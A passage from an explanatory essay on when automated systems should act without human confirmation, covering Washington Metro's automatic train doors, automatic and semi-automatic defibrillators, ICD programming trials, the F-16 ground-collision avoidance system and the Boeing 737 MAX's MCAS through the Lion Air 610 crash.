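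Before the Red Line restart on 5 December 2023, Metro completed more than 2,500 test openings and retrained its operators, according to *Metro enhancing customer rides with Auto Doors on the Red Line* (2023) by WMATA, the transit authority that runs the Metro. The tests could show that the system basically worked, but not that it was better than in 2008, because at two errors per million stops, 2,500 openings would almost certainly have produced no errors.

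The first months of service were a better test. WMATA's *Auto Doors now operating on all Metrorail lines* (2024) reports 1.3 million safe openings on the Red Line by July. At the 2008 error rate, about two or three wrong-side openings would be expected among that many, and the chance of none would be about 7%. If WMATA's count is complete, this is reasonable evidence that the old fault had gone or become rarer.

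### The time saved

Doors now open within 3 to 5 seconds of the train stopping. In December 2023, WMATA put the time saving at 10 to 15 seconds per stop. In July 2024, it put the saving at up to 10 seconds, without explaining the difference. The table shows the effect on a train that makes 25 stops.

| | Per stop | Over 25 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for automatic doors | 3–5 s | 1 min 15 s to 2 min 5 s |
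| Saving, 2023 figure | 10–15 s | 4 min 10 s to 6 min 15 s |
| Saving, 2024 figure | up to 10 s | up to 4 min 10 s |

The 2023 figures imply that passengers used to wait 13 to 20 seconds for the doors. The five-second rule accounts for only part of that wait. The operator also had to look out of the window and, at most stations, cross the cab to reach the platform-side controls.

A single rider who passes through seven stations saves perhaps a minute, but the railway saves about 56 hours of train time a day, at 10 seconds for each of 20,000 openings. Greater Greater Washington estimated in 2012 that the five-second wait alone added about 7,000 hours to riders' trips every weekday, assuming 740,000 trips of seven stations each. These totals count every second equally, although most riders would hardly notice a short delay. A short delay matters more when it causes a missed connection, as it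 did for the article's writer, who missed a train by moments and waited seven minutes for the next one.

In terms of the earlier inequality, having operators open the doors added harm as well as friction, so Metro had both a safety and a commercial argument for automatic doors.

### One car that stayed shut

On the evening of 13 December 2024, an eight-car train stopped correctly at Rockville and its doors opened automatically onto the platform, except on car 7098. Metro had isolated that car earlier, so it was dark and its doors stayed closed. An alarm appeared on the operator's display. Eighteen seconds after the platform-side doors opened, the operator pressed the button for the opposite side, opening those doors over the tracks for about 13 seconds. The operator then closed them and reported the error, and a search found nobody on the tracks.

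The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operations* (2025) includes Metro's interview with the operator, who had noticed the isolated car when picking up the train at Shady Grove, the end of the line. The operator did not know that it would set off an alarm after the doors opened. They became confused and pressed the wrong button while trying to open the remaining doors on the platform side.

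The automatic system had opened every door it could, so there was nothing to correct. Metro's rulebook required operators to tell the rail traffic controller about any doors that failed to open. One car was out of use, but the operator thought the system had failed to open its doors and tried to open them by hand.

Metro gave the cause as a failure of situational awareness, which describes the mistake without explaining it. A better clue is that the operator started in March 2024, three months after automatic opening returned to the Red Line, and so had probably opened doors by hand much less often than earlier operators. Finding the platform side is easy, but someone who does it at every stop has a routine to fall back on. This operator had to do it while dealing with an unfamiliar alarm. Bainbridge warned that automation gives operators less practice at the tasks they must take over when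 something goes wrong.

The design of the controls also mattered, because the right-side button still worked without any override after the equipment had opened the doors on the left. Metro responded with refresher training, a reissued notice and hourly radio announcements reminding operators to use the automatic doors. Like the five-second wait, these measures all depend on the operator's memory or attention.

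The same report covers three other events from the last two months of 2024, when Metro required trains to use automatic opening:

- At Bethesda, where the escalators had failed, a controller told an operator to pass through the station but pick up anyone waiting. The operator had never done this in service, stopped 331 feet short of the marker to reach the passengers, and opened doors that were beyond the platform.
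- At Franconia-Springfield, an operator stopped 56 feet short, apparently believing that the train had six cars instead of eight, and opened the doors by hand without permission.
- At Pentagon, an operator who had slept 3.5 hours in the previous 24 pressed the berth button and then hit the door button for the wrong side while swinging their hand.

In all four events, a person pressed the button that opened the wrong doors. Only two of them fit the pattern of someone with little practice handling a rare exception. Of the other two, Franconia-Springfield looks like the 2008 confusion over whether a train had six or eight cars, and Pentagon was a slip by a tired person standing near a live button.

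### Why operators still close the doors

Metro's operators have always closed the doors by hand, even when opening was automatic. WMATA's *Frequently Asked Questions (Auto Doors)* calls the current system an "auto-open, manual-close combo" and says the operator looks out the cab window to make sure everyone is safely on or off.

The doors can open automatically because opening depends on where the train is, which track equipment can establish reliably. A person closes them because closing depends on what passengers are doing, and a transmitter on the track cannot detect someone who is halfway through a door or helping a slower companion. Waiting for a person to check adds a few seconds, a minor delay compared with closing a door on a passenger.

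One drawback of opening the doors automatically but closing them manually is that operators still use the door controls at every stop. An operator who does this dozens of times a shift can press the wrong button, so an interlock on the opening buttons would be useful even though nobody needs those buttons at a normal stop.

When operators have to open the doors themselves, Metro recommends "point and call". The operator points at a safety indication, such as a signal or a display in the cab, and says aloud what it shows before acting. An operator can wait five seconds while thinking about something else, but pointing and speaking require them to look at the indication and state what they see, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake. In 2024 Metro's safety managers planned to offer the method as an optional tool, and by 2025 Metro was telling operators in its hourly radio announcements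 to use it for manual openings.

How much point and call helps is unclear. The Rockville operator had trained in it six months before the event and could explain it afterwards. Operators also get little practice if they use the method only for manual openings and such openings are rare. They could keep up the habit by using it each time they close the doors.

### More events after the change

Brian Dwyer, Metro's chief operating officer, told METRO Magazine that automatic doors eliminate human error from the operation. The number of door events has increased since automatic doors returned. The figures below come from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's investigations and its *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026).

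| Year | How the doors opened | Improper door operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | By hand, except on the Red Line from 5 December | 16 |
| 2024 | Automatically on the Red Line, and on other lines from 8 July | 25 |
| 2025 | Automatically on all lines | 37 |

In a statement that appears in WTOP's *Metro watchdog group concerned over rise in Metrorail door incidents* (2025), Metro compared the 27 events up to 1 September 2025 with 13 million door operations a year and gave the rate as 0.000002%. The correct result is about 0.0002%, a hundred times higher, but this still divides eight months of events by a full year of operations. The full-year count of 37 gives 2.8 events per million operations. Since 20,000 openings a day make only about 7 million a year, the 13 million probably includes closings. In that case, there were about 5 events per million openings.

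That is still very rare, but it is higher than the rate of about 2 per million at which Metro abandoned the automatic system in 2008. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the older one covers only wrong-side openings by the automatic equipment, while the newer one also includes doors opened short of the platform and can include mechanical faults.

Growth in service cannot explain the rise, because Metro would have had to run more than twice as many trains in 2025 as in 2023. Better reporting might explain some of it, since the Archives error became known only because a technician spoke up. Operators may also have become worse at opening doors by hand. The late 2024 cases are consistent with that, but the annual counts do not separate automatic openings from manual ones, so they cannot show how often each goes wrong. If people caused most of the 37 events, they did so in far fewer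 manual openings than in 2023, so the risk per manual opening must have risen steeply.

### Automatic driving returns

Metro has also returned to automatic train operation, in which trains drive themselves. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved it on the Red Line in December 2024, and Metro was using it on every line by June 2025. Station overruns, in which a train runs past its stopping point, then increased markedly. The commission counted 1,904 in 2025, under manual and automatic driving together, and called the increase an "unintended outcome" of the change. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, but Metro reported 1,071 safety events of every kind in 2024, so if it reported overruns the same way in both years, they rose by more than three-quarters.

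In an overrun, the train goes past the end of the platform and cannot let passengers on or off there. It could strike workers or equipment on the track, and passengers might be unable to leave it in an emergency. Metro updated the software on its 7000-series cars, and the Green and Yellow lines then had fewer overruns than the Red Line had at first. The number rose again when automatic driving reached the Blue, Orange and Silver lines. Metro now downloads data from every overrun to find out whether the train, the track equipment or the operator caused it.

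These errors matter because the doors can open automatically only when the train is correctly berthed. If it stops in the wrong place, the doors should stay shut, which is safe, but the operator must then decide what to do about the passengers waiting to get off. At Franconia-Springfield, an operator in that position opened the doors by hand. Less accurate driving could therefore create more situations in which operators make door errors.

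In July 2026, after repeated problems with people getting onto the tracks, Metro announced plans for platform doors and barriers on the Red Line (WTOP, *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line*, 2026). Barriers along the platform edge would not protect passengers when train doors open on the side away from the platform. Platform doors would make accurate stopping more important, because the train's doors have to line up with them.

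## Defibrillators with and without a shock button

Stations, offices and sports halls often keep an automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable device that gives the heart an electric shock. A delay in treating cardiac arrest can be fatal, and the rescuer may never have seen an AED before. A semi-automatic AED advises a shock and waits for the rescuer to confirm by pressing a button. A fully automatic AED warns everyone to stand clear and then gives the shock by itself.

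### From the pads to the shock

Most sudden cardiac deaths begin with ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. A shock can end the fibrillation. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) cites an 85% success rate for defibrillation in the first minute and a 10% drop in survival for each further minute without treatment.

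One study compared semi-automatic and fully automatic external defibrillators (AEDs) using a training device that gives no current. The rescuer opens the lid, pulls a handle to release two adhesive pads and sticks them to the patient's chest, following voice prompts. The device then starts analysing the heart rhythm without further command and finishes after 10 seconds. If a shock can treat the rhythm, the device charges. The semi-automatic version is ready 18 seconds after the analysis began and sounds a tone until the rescuer presses the button. The fully automatic version gives the simulated shock at 21 seconds.

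Both versions analyse the rhythm in the same way, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of the button. Their voice prompts also differ, which complicates some of the results.

Hesitating over the button also prolongs the pause in chest compressions, because everyone has to let go of the patient before the shock. International guidelines allow a pause of at most 10 seconds, according to Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022) in *Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*.

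### Untrained rescuers with manikins

*A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005) compared how untrained nursing students used fully automatic defibrillators and semi-automatic ones, which have a shock button. According to a summary by the defibrillator company Avive, *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, students with the fully automatic version followed the protocol better, and the time they took to give three shocks varied less. Avive puts the error rate at 0% with the fully automatic version and 7% with the semi-automatic one, but does not explain what counted as an error.

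*Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) examined the main worry about removing the shock button, that the device may shock someone touching the patient. The researchers randomly assigned 176 untrained people to use a defibrillator with or without the button. Each treated a manikin while a bystander touched its upper arm. The researchers excluded cases with technical problems or protocol breaches, leaving 150 to analyse.

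The rescuers kept clear during the shock in 65% of cases, with no difference between the versions. The bystander was clear in 37% of cases with the fully automatic version and 23% with the button, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both people were clear in 34% of cases with the fully automatic version and 18% with the button (p = 0.03), so about four in five people who had to press the button did so while somebody was touching the manikin. The researchers suggest that the fully automatic version's extra instructions helped, and that people using the button interacted less with the bystander. A semi-automatic device with the same extra instructions might therefore do as well.

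Avive also reports the time from attaching the pads to the first shock, for groups of the same sizes as in this experiment. With the fully automatic version, it averaged 22 seconds and ranged from 18 to 29. With the button, it averaged 24 seconds and ranged from 11 to 99. Based on the survival figures above, the two-second difference in averages would have almost no effect, but an extra 75 seconds would lower survival by more than 10%.

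Beckers and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students, half with each version. Each student worked alone on a manikin without instruction, then tried again a week later after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation.

| | With a button | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first shock, before the lecture | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Average time to first shock, after the lecture | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
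| Gave a shock while clear of the manikin, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Gave a shock while clear of the manikin, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

Here, the fully automatic defibrillator was slower than the one with a shock button. Its built-in three-second delay explains only part of the difference, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that the timing and wording of the prompts also contributed.

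The percentages don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. After the lecture, every student with a button gave a shock, but five of the 118 were touching the manikin when they did. With the fully automatic version, three students gave no shock, and the other 115 were all clear of the manikin. The voice prompts had confused those three, who switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. The lecture had covered defibrillators only in general, so it may have led them to expect a button. Removing a confirmation step can therefore cause missed actions if users don't know it is gone.

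Manikin studies are better evidence of how people handle the controls than of how many patients would survive. These experiments involved no real patients, and Beckers and colleagues told their students at the start that the patient had no circulation, so the students did not have to recognise a cardiac arrest. The students were also young and had chosen to study medicine. In the bystander experiment, the analysis included 68 people who used the fully automatic version and 82 who used the version with a button. If the original groups were about equal, the researchers excluded more people from the fully automatic group, which could have affected the comparison.

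### What the rescuer can check

A rescuer with no medical training can see whether anyone is touching the patient but cannot tell whether the heart rhythm needs a shock. A person in ventricular fibrillation looks much like one whose heart has no electrical activity, a condition that a shock cannot treat. In the earlier inequality, d is therefore close to zero for errors in the rhythm analysis. When the analysis is right, the button adds only the risk that the rescuer fails to press it.

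In the bystander experiment, the shock button prevented no more contact with the patient than the automatic warning did, and perhaps less, although d for such contact could in principle be high.

The two possible errors also differ greatly in the harm they can cause. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) say that the risk of an accidental shock harming rescuers is low, and that no harm is greater than failing to act when someone needs resuscitation and defibrillation. Beckers and colleagues regard it as a rhetorical question whether to withhold an advised shock or give it automatically after a delay.

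The British guidelines describe both versions without preferring either. They tell rescuers to make sure nobody touches the person during the analysis or the shock, and rescuers can follow that instruction whether or not there is a button. The evidence slightly favours the fully automatic version for untrained users, provided its prompts make clear there is nothing to press, but the evidence is too limited to justify replacing AEDs that already work.

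### A vest whose wearer can stop the shock

Some patients at risk of cardiac arrest for a few weeks or months wear a defibrillator as a vest. It monitors the heart through electrodes on the skin. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders, then gives a shock unless the wearer presses the response buttons. The wearer can therefore veto the shock, using information that the vest lacks. Anyone who can respond is conscious, so their heart is still pumping enough blood to delay the shock safely. If the wearer has collapsed, nobody presses the buttons and the vest gives the shock.

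The wearer's ability to veto a shock matters because the vest often raises false alarms. In *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021) counted 10,653 alarms among 456 Swiss patients, who wore the vest for two months on average. They reviewed the 2,996 alarms that lasted at least 30 seconds and found 111 genuine dangerous rhythms, about 1% of all alarms. Most of the rest were artefacts, electrical noise that the vest mistook for a heart rhythm. No patient received an inappropriate shock.

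Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024), in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, found 3,019 false alarms among 134 patients in Berlin. The wearers stopped 61% of them, the rest ended automatically, and again none led to a shock. Wearers do much better than the pilots who approved faulty flight plans, probably because they only have to judge whether they are awake and feeling well. The veto sometimes fails. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report inappropriate shocks in 105 of 19,598 German patients, or 0.5%.

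Wearers also stop shocks when the vest has correctly detected a dangerous rhythm. In a European registry described by De Sensi and colleagues, 22 patients stopped 47 shocks. In 24 of those cases, the alarm was for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the main pumping chambers that can turn into fibrillation. The patients had stayed conscious long enough to press the buttons. Nobody can know how they would have fared with a shock, but these cases suggest that a dangerous rhythm does not always need immediate treatment.

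The alarms inconvenience patients. One patient in Berlin stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then had a sudden cardiac death. This is only one case, and in both studies patients with many alarms wore their vests for as many hours a day as the others. But wearing a vest for longer also gives it more time to produce false alarms, which could hide a tendency for alarms to make patients wear it less.

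### Implanted defibrillators and a slower rule

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) stays in the patient's body for years and acts without human confirmation. Ventricular fibrillation causes unconsciousness within seconds, and there may be nobody nearby to approve a shock. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the trigger. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the trigger's first step, in which the heart rate must exceed a programmed limit for a programmed time. The device then gives a shock or tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that can end a fast rhythm without a shock.

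A fast heart rate can also come from exercise or from a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers, which is usually less dangerous. A shock in either case is a false trip, the process-plant term for an unnecessary protective action. The shock is painful and can itself set off a dangerous rhythm.

Doctors used to program ICDs to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors knew this caused more inappropriate shocks but believed rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this assumption in 2012.

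The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ICD settings. All had received the device as a precaution, before having any life-threatening rhythm. In the table, inappropriate therapy includes both shocks and pacing. The last two columns compare each group's rate with that of the conventional group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Setting | When the ICD acted | Inappropriate therapy | Deaths from any cause |
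|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) |
| Delayed | From 170, after a 60-second wait (less for the fastest rhythms) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both new settings reduced inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters, and De Sensi and colleagues report no increase in fainting. Deaths fell by 55% with the high-rate setting and by 44% with the delayed setting, though the 44% reduction was not quite statistically significant.

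The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on inappropriate therapy. Only 71 patients died during an average follow-up of 1.4 years, so the confidence interval for the high-rate setting runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in deaths. Another trial, ADVANCE III, tested a longer wait in 1,902 patients, comparing ICDs that acted after 30 fast beats out of 40 with ICDs that acted after 18 out of 24. According to De Sensi and colleagues, the longer wait reduced all therapies by 37%, but deaths fell by only 13%, which could easily be chance.

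It is also unclear why fewer patients died. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that patients who had received inappropriate therapy were 2.6 times as likely to die, and those who had received appropriate shocks 6.3 times as likely. Sicker hearts produce more dangerous rhythms, so these figures do not show that the shocks caused the deaths. Patients who had received only appropriate pacing had no higher risk. Even in an analysis that accounted for these therapies, conventional programming doubled the risk of death compared with high-rate programming, so the therapies may not explain the whole difference.

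Waiting helps because many dangerous rhythms stop by themselves, and a device that acts at once also treats the ones that would have stopped. The delayed setting uses part of the available time to collect more evidence, whereas confirmation would use it to wait for a person's answer. A later analysis of MADIT-RIT, which De Sensi and colleagues summarise, found that longer detection let many rhythms end without treatment while the persistent ones still received it.

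The high-rate setting reduces false trips, but the device then ignores some dangerous rhythms below 200 beats a minute. In the news report *AHA*, Stuart quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, whose editorial on the trial advised doctors to wait for "certainty of detection". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, but expected fewer deaths overall.

### How the settings have changed

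After the MADIT-RIT trial, doctors adopted settings that made defibrillators slower to treat. In Japan, according to *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, the limit for the treatment zone covering slower heart rates had been 150 to 170 beats a minute. The recommended limit became at least 170, with either a 60-second delay or monitoring alone. A 2015 international consensus statement included starting detection at 185 to 200 beats a minute in its strongest class of recommendation, according to *Return‐to‐play in athletes with transvenous and subcutaneous implantable cardiac defibrillator*.

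*A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes a recent use of these settings, in which the ICDs monitored rhythms between 170 and 200 beats a minute without treating them. Above 200 they waited about nine seconds before acting, and above 250 they acted sooner because such a fast rhythm can quickly cut off the blood supply. These settings give the device more time to gather evidence when the patient can probably tolerate the delay.

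Some patients have suffered harm under the new settings. After reports of such cases, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the instructions for individual manufacturers' devices. They warn that these reports are one-sided, because an ICD records in detail when it fails to treat a dangerous rhythm, but a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it. They therefore give more weight to randomised trials and large registries than to individual cases. This is sound for choosing a general setting, but case reports are useful for finding a fault in a particular device.

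The right settings depend on the patient. An athlete's heart may reach 190 beats a minute during normal exercise, so the athletes' review suggests a limit above 200 and a longer wait, in line with a 2024 consensus. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that inappropriate shocks fell sharply after doctors raised children's limits to 220 or more and lengthened the detection time, and that the devices did not miss life-threatening rhythms. This was a comparison over time, so other improvements in care may have helped. Many patients have ICDs that doctors programmed before the trials, and these follow the old rule until someone changes the settings.

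Better sensing can reduce inappropriate shocks without delaying treatment. A newer type of ICD has its lead outside the heart and blood vessels, where it can pick up signals from the upper chambers and count them as extra beats. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* found that 7.1% of patients received an inappropriate shock within a year when the device had software to recognise those signals, compared with 9.8% in an earlier trial without it. The software probably explains only part of the difference, because inappropriate shocks from this specific error fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and doctors had also gained experience with the device.

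*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving ICD patients a veto like the one on the vest. A phone or smartwatch would sound an alarm before treatment, and a patient who felt well could press a button to stop the treatment. If the patient did not answer, treatment would go ahead as it does now. The alarm would repeat about every 10 seconds at first, in case the patient later lost consciousness, and the ICD could ignore the refusal above a set heart rate.

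The app is still hypothetical, and it would create new ways to miss a necessary shock, since a bystander could press the button or a hacker could interfere with the app. The potential gain is also smaller than with the vest because, according to Noordman and colleagues, 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock over four years under modern programming. For some patients the warning might be more useful than the veto, since it would give a driver time to pull over or someone on a ladder time to climb down.

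## Automatic flight commands: fighter-jet ground avoidance and the Boeing 737 MAX

An implanted defibrillator acts without confirmation because its patient may be unconscious. A fighter pilot can also lose consciousness while the jet is diving towards the ground, and the US Air Force's F-16s carry software that then takes over and pulls the aircraft up. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that pitched the aircraft without the pilots' confirmation. It pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor gave a false reading, and 346 people died in two crashes.

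### The last moment to pull up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they don't realise how close it is. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The system is a software update and needs no new sensors. Skoog explains how it works in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 presentation on the test programme.

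The software starts with a digital map of ground heights and the aircraft's position and velocity. It scans the map around the expected flight path, sorts the points into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. These points form a simple outline of the ground ahead.

The software also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. That path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and a climb. The calculation accounts for the aircraft's weight, the load it is carrying and the available thrust. The system does not intervene while the path clears the outline by a safe margin. When waiting any longer would use up that margin, the autopilot takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the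 ground.

The height that triggers a recovery therefore depends on the jet's flight path. A jet flying level over a plain needs little room to pull up, while one in a steep dive may need thousands of feet. For the same reason, the engineers measured the safety margin in time. Skoog's "available reaction time" runs from the start of the recovery to the last moment at which it could have started and still worked. The first test runs left at least four seconds, and later ones went down to 1.5. An aircraft diving vertically at 500 knots loses about 1,270 feet in 1.5 seconds, but one in a shallow dive loses much less.

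### Why a warning was not enough

Earlier systems warned the pilot, who then had to pull up. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argue that any further large fall in accidents requires a system that takes control, because a warning only works if the pilot acts on it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a pilot may fail to respond after becoming unconscious or disoriented in a hard turn, or while overloaded or fixated on a target in combat.

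A disoriented pilot may hear the warning and still do the wrong thing. If the pilot doesn't realize the aircraft is upside down, pulling back on the stick brings it closer to the ground. The automatic recovery avoids this by rolling the aircraft upright first.

A warning also has to come earlier than an automatic recovery, to give the pilot time to respond. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at targets on purpose, so an early warning would sound many times when the pilot had the aircraft under control, and pilots might learn to ignore it.

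Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness from high g-forces over a training range in Nevada, in separate incidents. Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the rest of the recovery, but a system that required their approval to begin it would have acted too late.

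### Avoiding collisions comes third

Skoog lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Although the system exists to prevent collisions, putting that requirement last makes sense, because a system that kept pulling up during attack runs would probably soon be switched off.

"Do no harm" means that the software may move the aircraft only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. It therefore checks its data and calculations before it commands a recovery. If a check fails, the pilot keeps control, even if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The designers accepted that the software would sometimes fail to act when needed so that it would take fewer dangerous actions.

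The second requirement explains why the system triggers so late. By the time only an immediate 5-g pull will clear the ground, a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is would normally be pulling already. Few pilots who have not pulled by then would want to refuse the maneuver, and there is no time to ask them. In the earlier inequality, p is therefore very small, and d is zero if the pilot is unconscious.

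The system can still act when the pilot doesn't want it to, for instance if its map is wrong. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the path predictions and height margins since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and to reduce unwanted activations. An unwanted activation may spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft close above, but it usually moves the jet in the safe direction, away from the ground.

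The pilot can stop an F-16's recovery at any time, according to Airforce Technology. Whether pilots should always have that power was debated. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that an early test team provided an override that always worked because pilots insisted on final authority. Extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots then changed the team's attitude. The problem with such an override is that a disoriented pilot may be sure that a correct recovery is wrong. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also start the F-16's recovery manually.

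### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory officially credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The system was still in service on F-16s in May 2026, when Holloman Air Force Base published photographs of airmen working on its components.

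Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. It is harder when the pilot was awake, as in an early case reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the count of saves cannot confirm this because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

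### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and farther forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that these changes would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as an approach to a stall. A light column makes it easier to pull the nose up too far.

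Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which tended to lower the nose. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column to keep the nose up, which created the heavier feel that the rules require. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

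The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but a high reading from just one was enough to activate MCAS. The designers assumed that the sensor would be right, or that the pilots would deal with the result if it was wrong.

### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing first intended MCAS for high angles of attack at medium speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect when the aircraft is slow, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had pilots reassess the danger in a simulator and left MCAS's hazard rating unchanged.

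MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and it could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset the system, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Each activation moved the stabiliser further, whatever its current position. After several activations, the pilots might be unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone.

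Boeing engineers considered whether repeated activations called for a redesign. According to ThePrint, the company decided against one because it assumed pilots could respond.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the equipment's safety requirements were, and it depended on the pilot's ability to override the system quickly. ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted that quickly would stop it after about 1.1 degrees, less than half of a full activation.

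Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. However, Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which also sets off the stick shaker, a loud vibration of the control column that warns of a stall. The fault also corrupts the speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit and produces alerts about the mismatch. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how all these alerts together would affect pilots.

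Boeing had some evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing knew of problems with pilot response during certification, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The committee's *Final Committee Report* includes a ten-second MCAS test scenario by a Boeing test pilot, labeled "catastrophic".

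### Lion Air flight 610

The first accident aircraft had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the left side. Indonesia's final investigation report, which the FAA quotes, found that an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. Its readings were about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor's.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off with this fault and survived. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight. MCAS activated several times after the crew retracted the flaps, and they trimmed against it each time. The captain then disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. ThePrint reports that they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening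 and stop MCAS.

The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts. But the aircraft's log did not mention the stick shaker or the checklist that had stopped the stabiliser, according to the final report's contributing factors (reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). The next crew therefore did not know about the problem or how to solve it.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the following morning. The first officer asked an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which suggests that the crew didn't know which instruments to believe. After MCAS activated twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented it from activating. But pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS at the time, and the crew retracted the flaps. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed against each activation but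 did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

This crew did much of what Boeing expected. They felt the column grow heavier and used the trim switches to relieve the force. That would have ended the problem in the simulator, but on flight 610 every release of the switches started another five-second countdown.

An alert showing that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have helped. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display.

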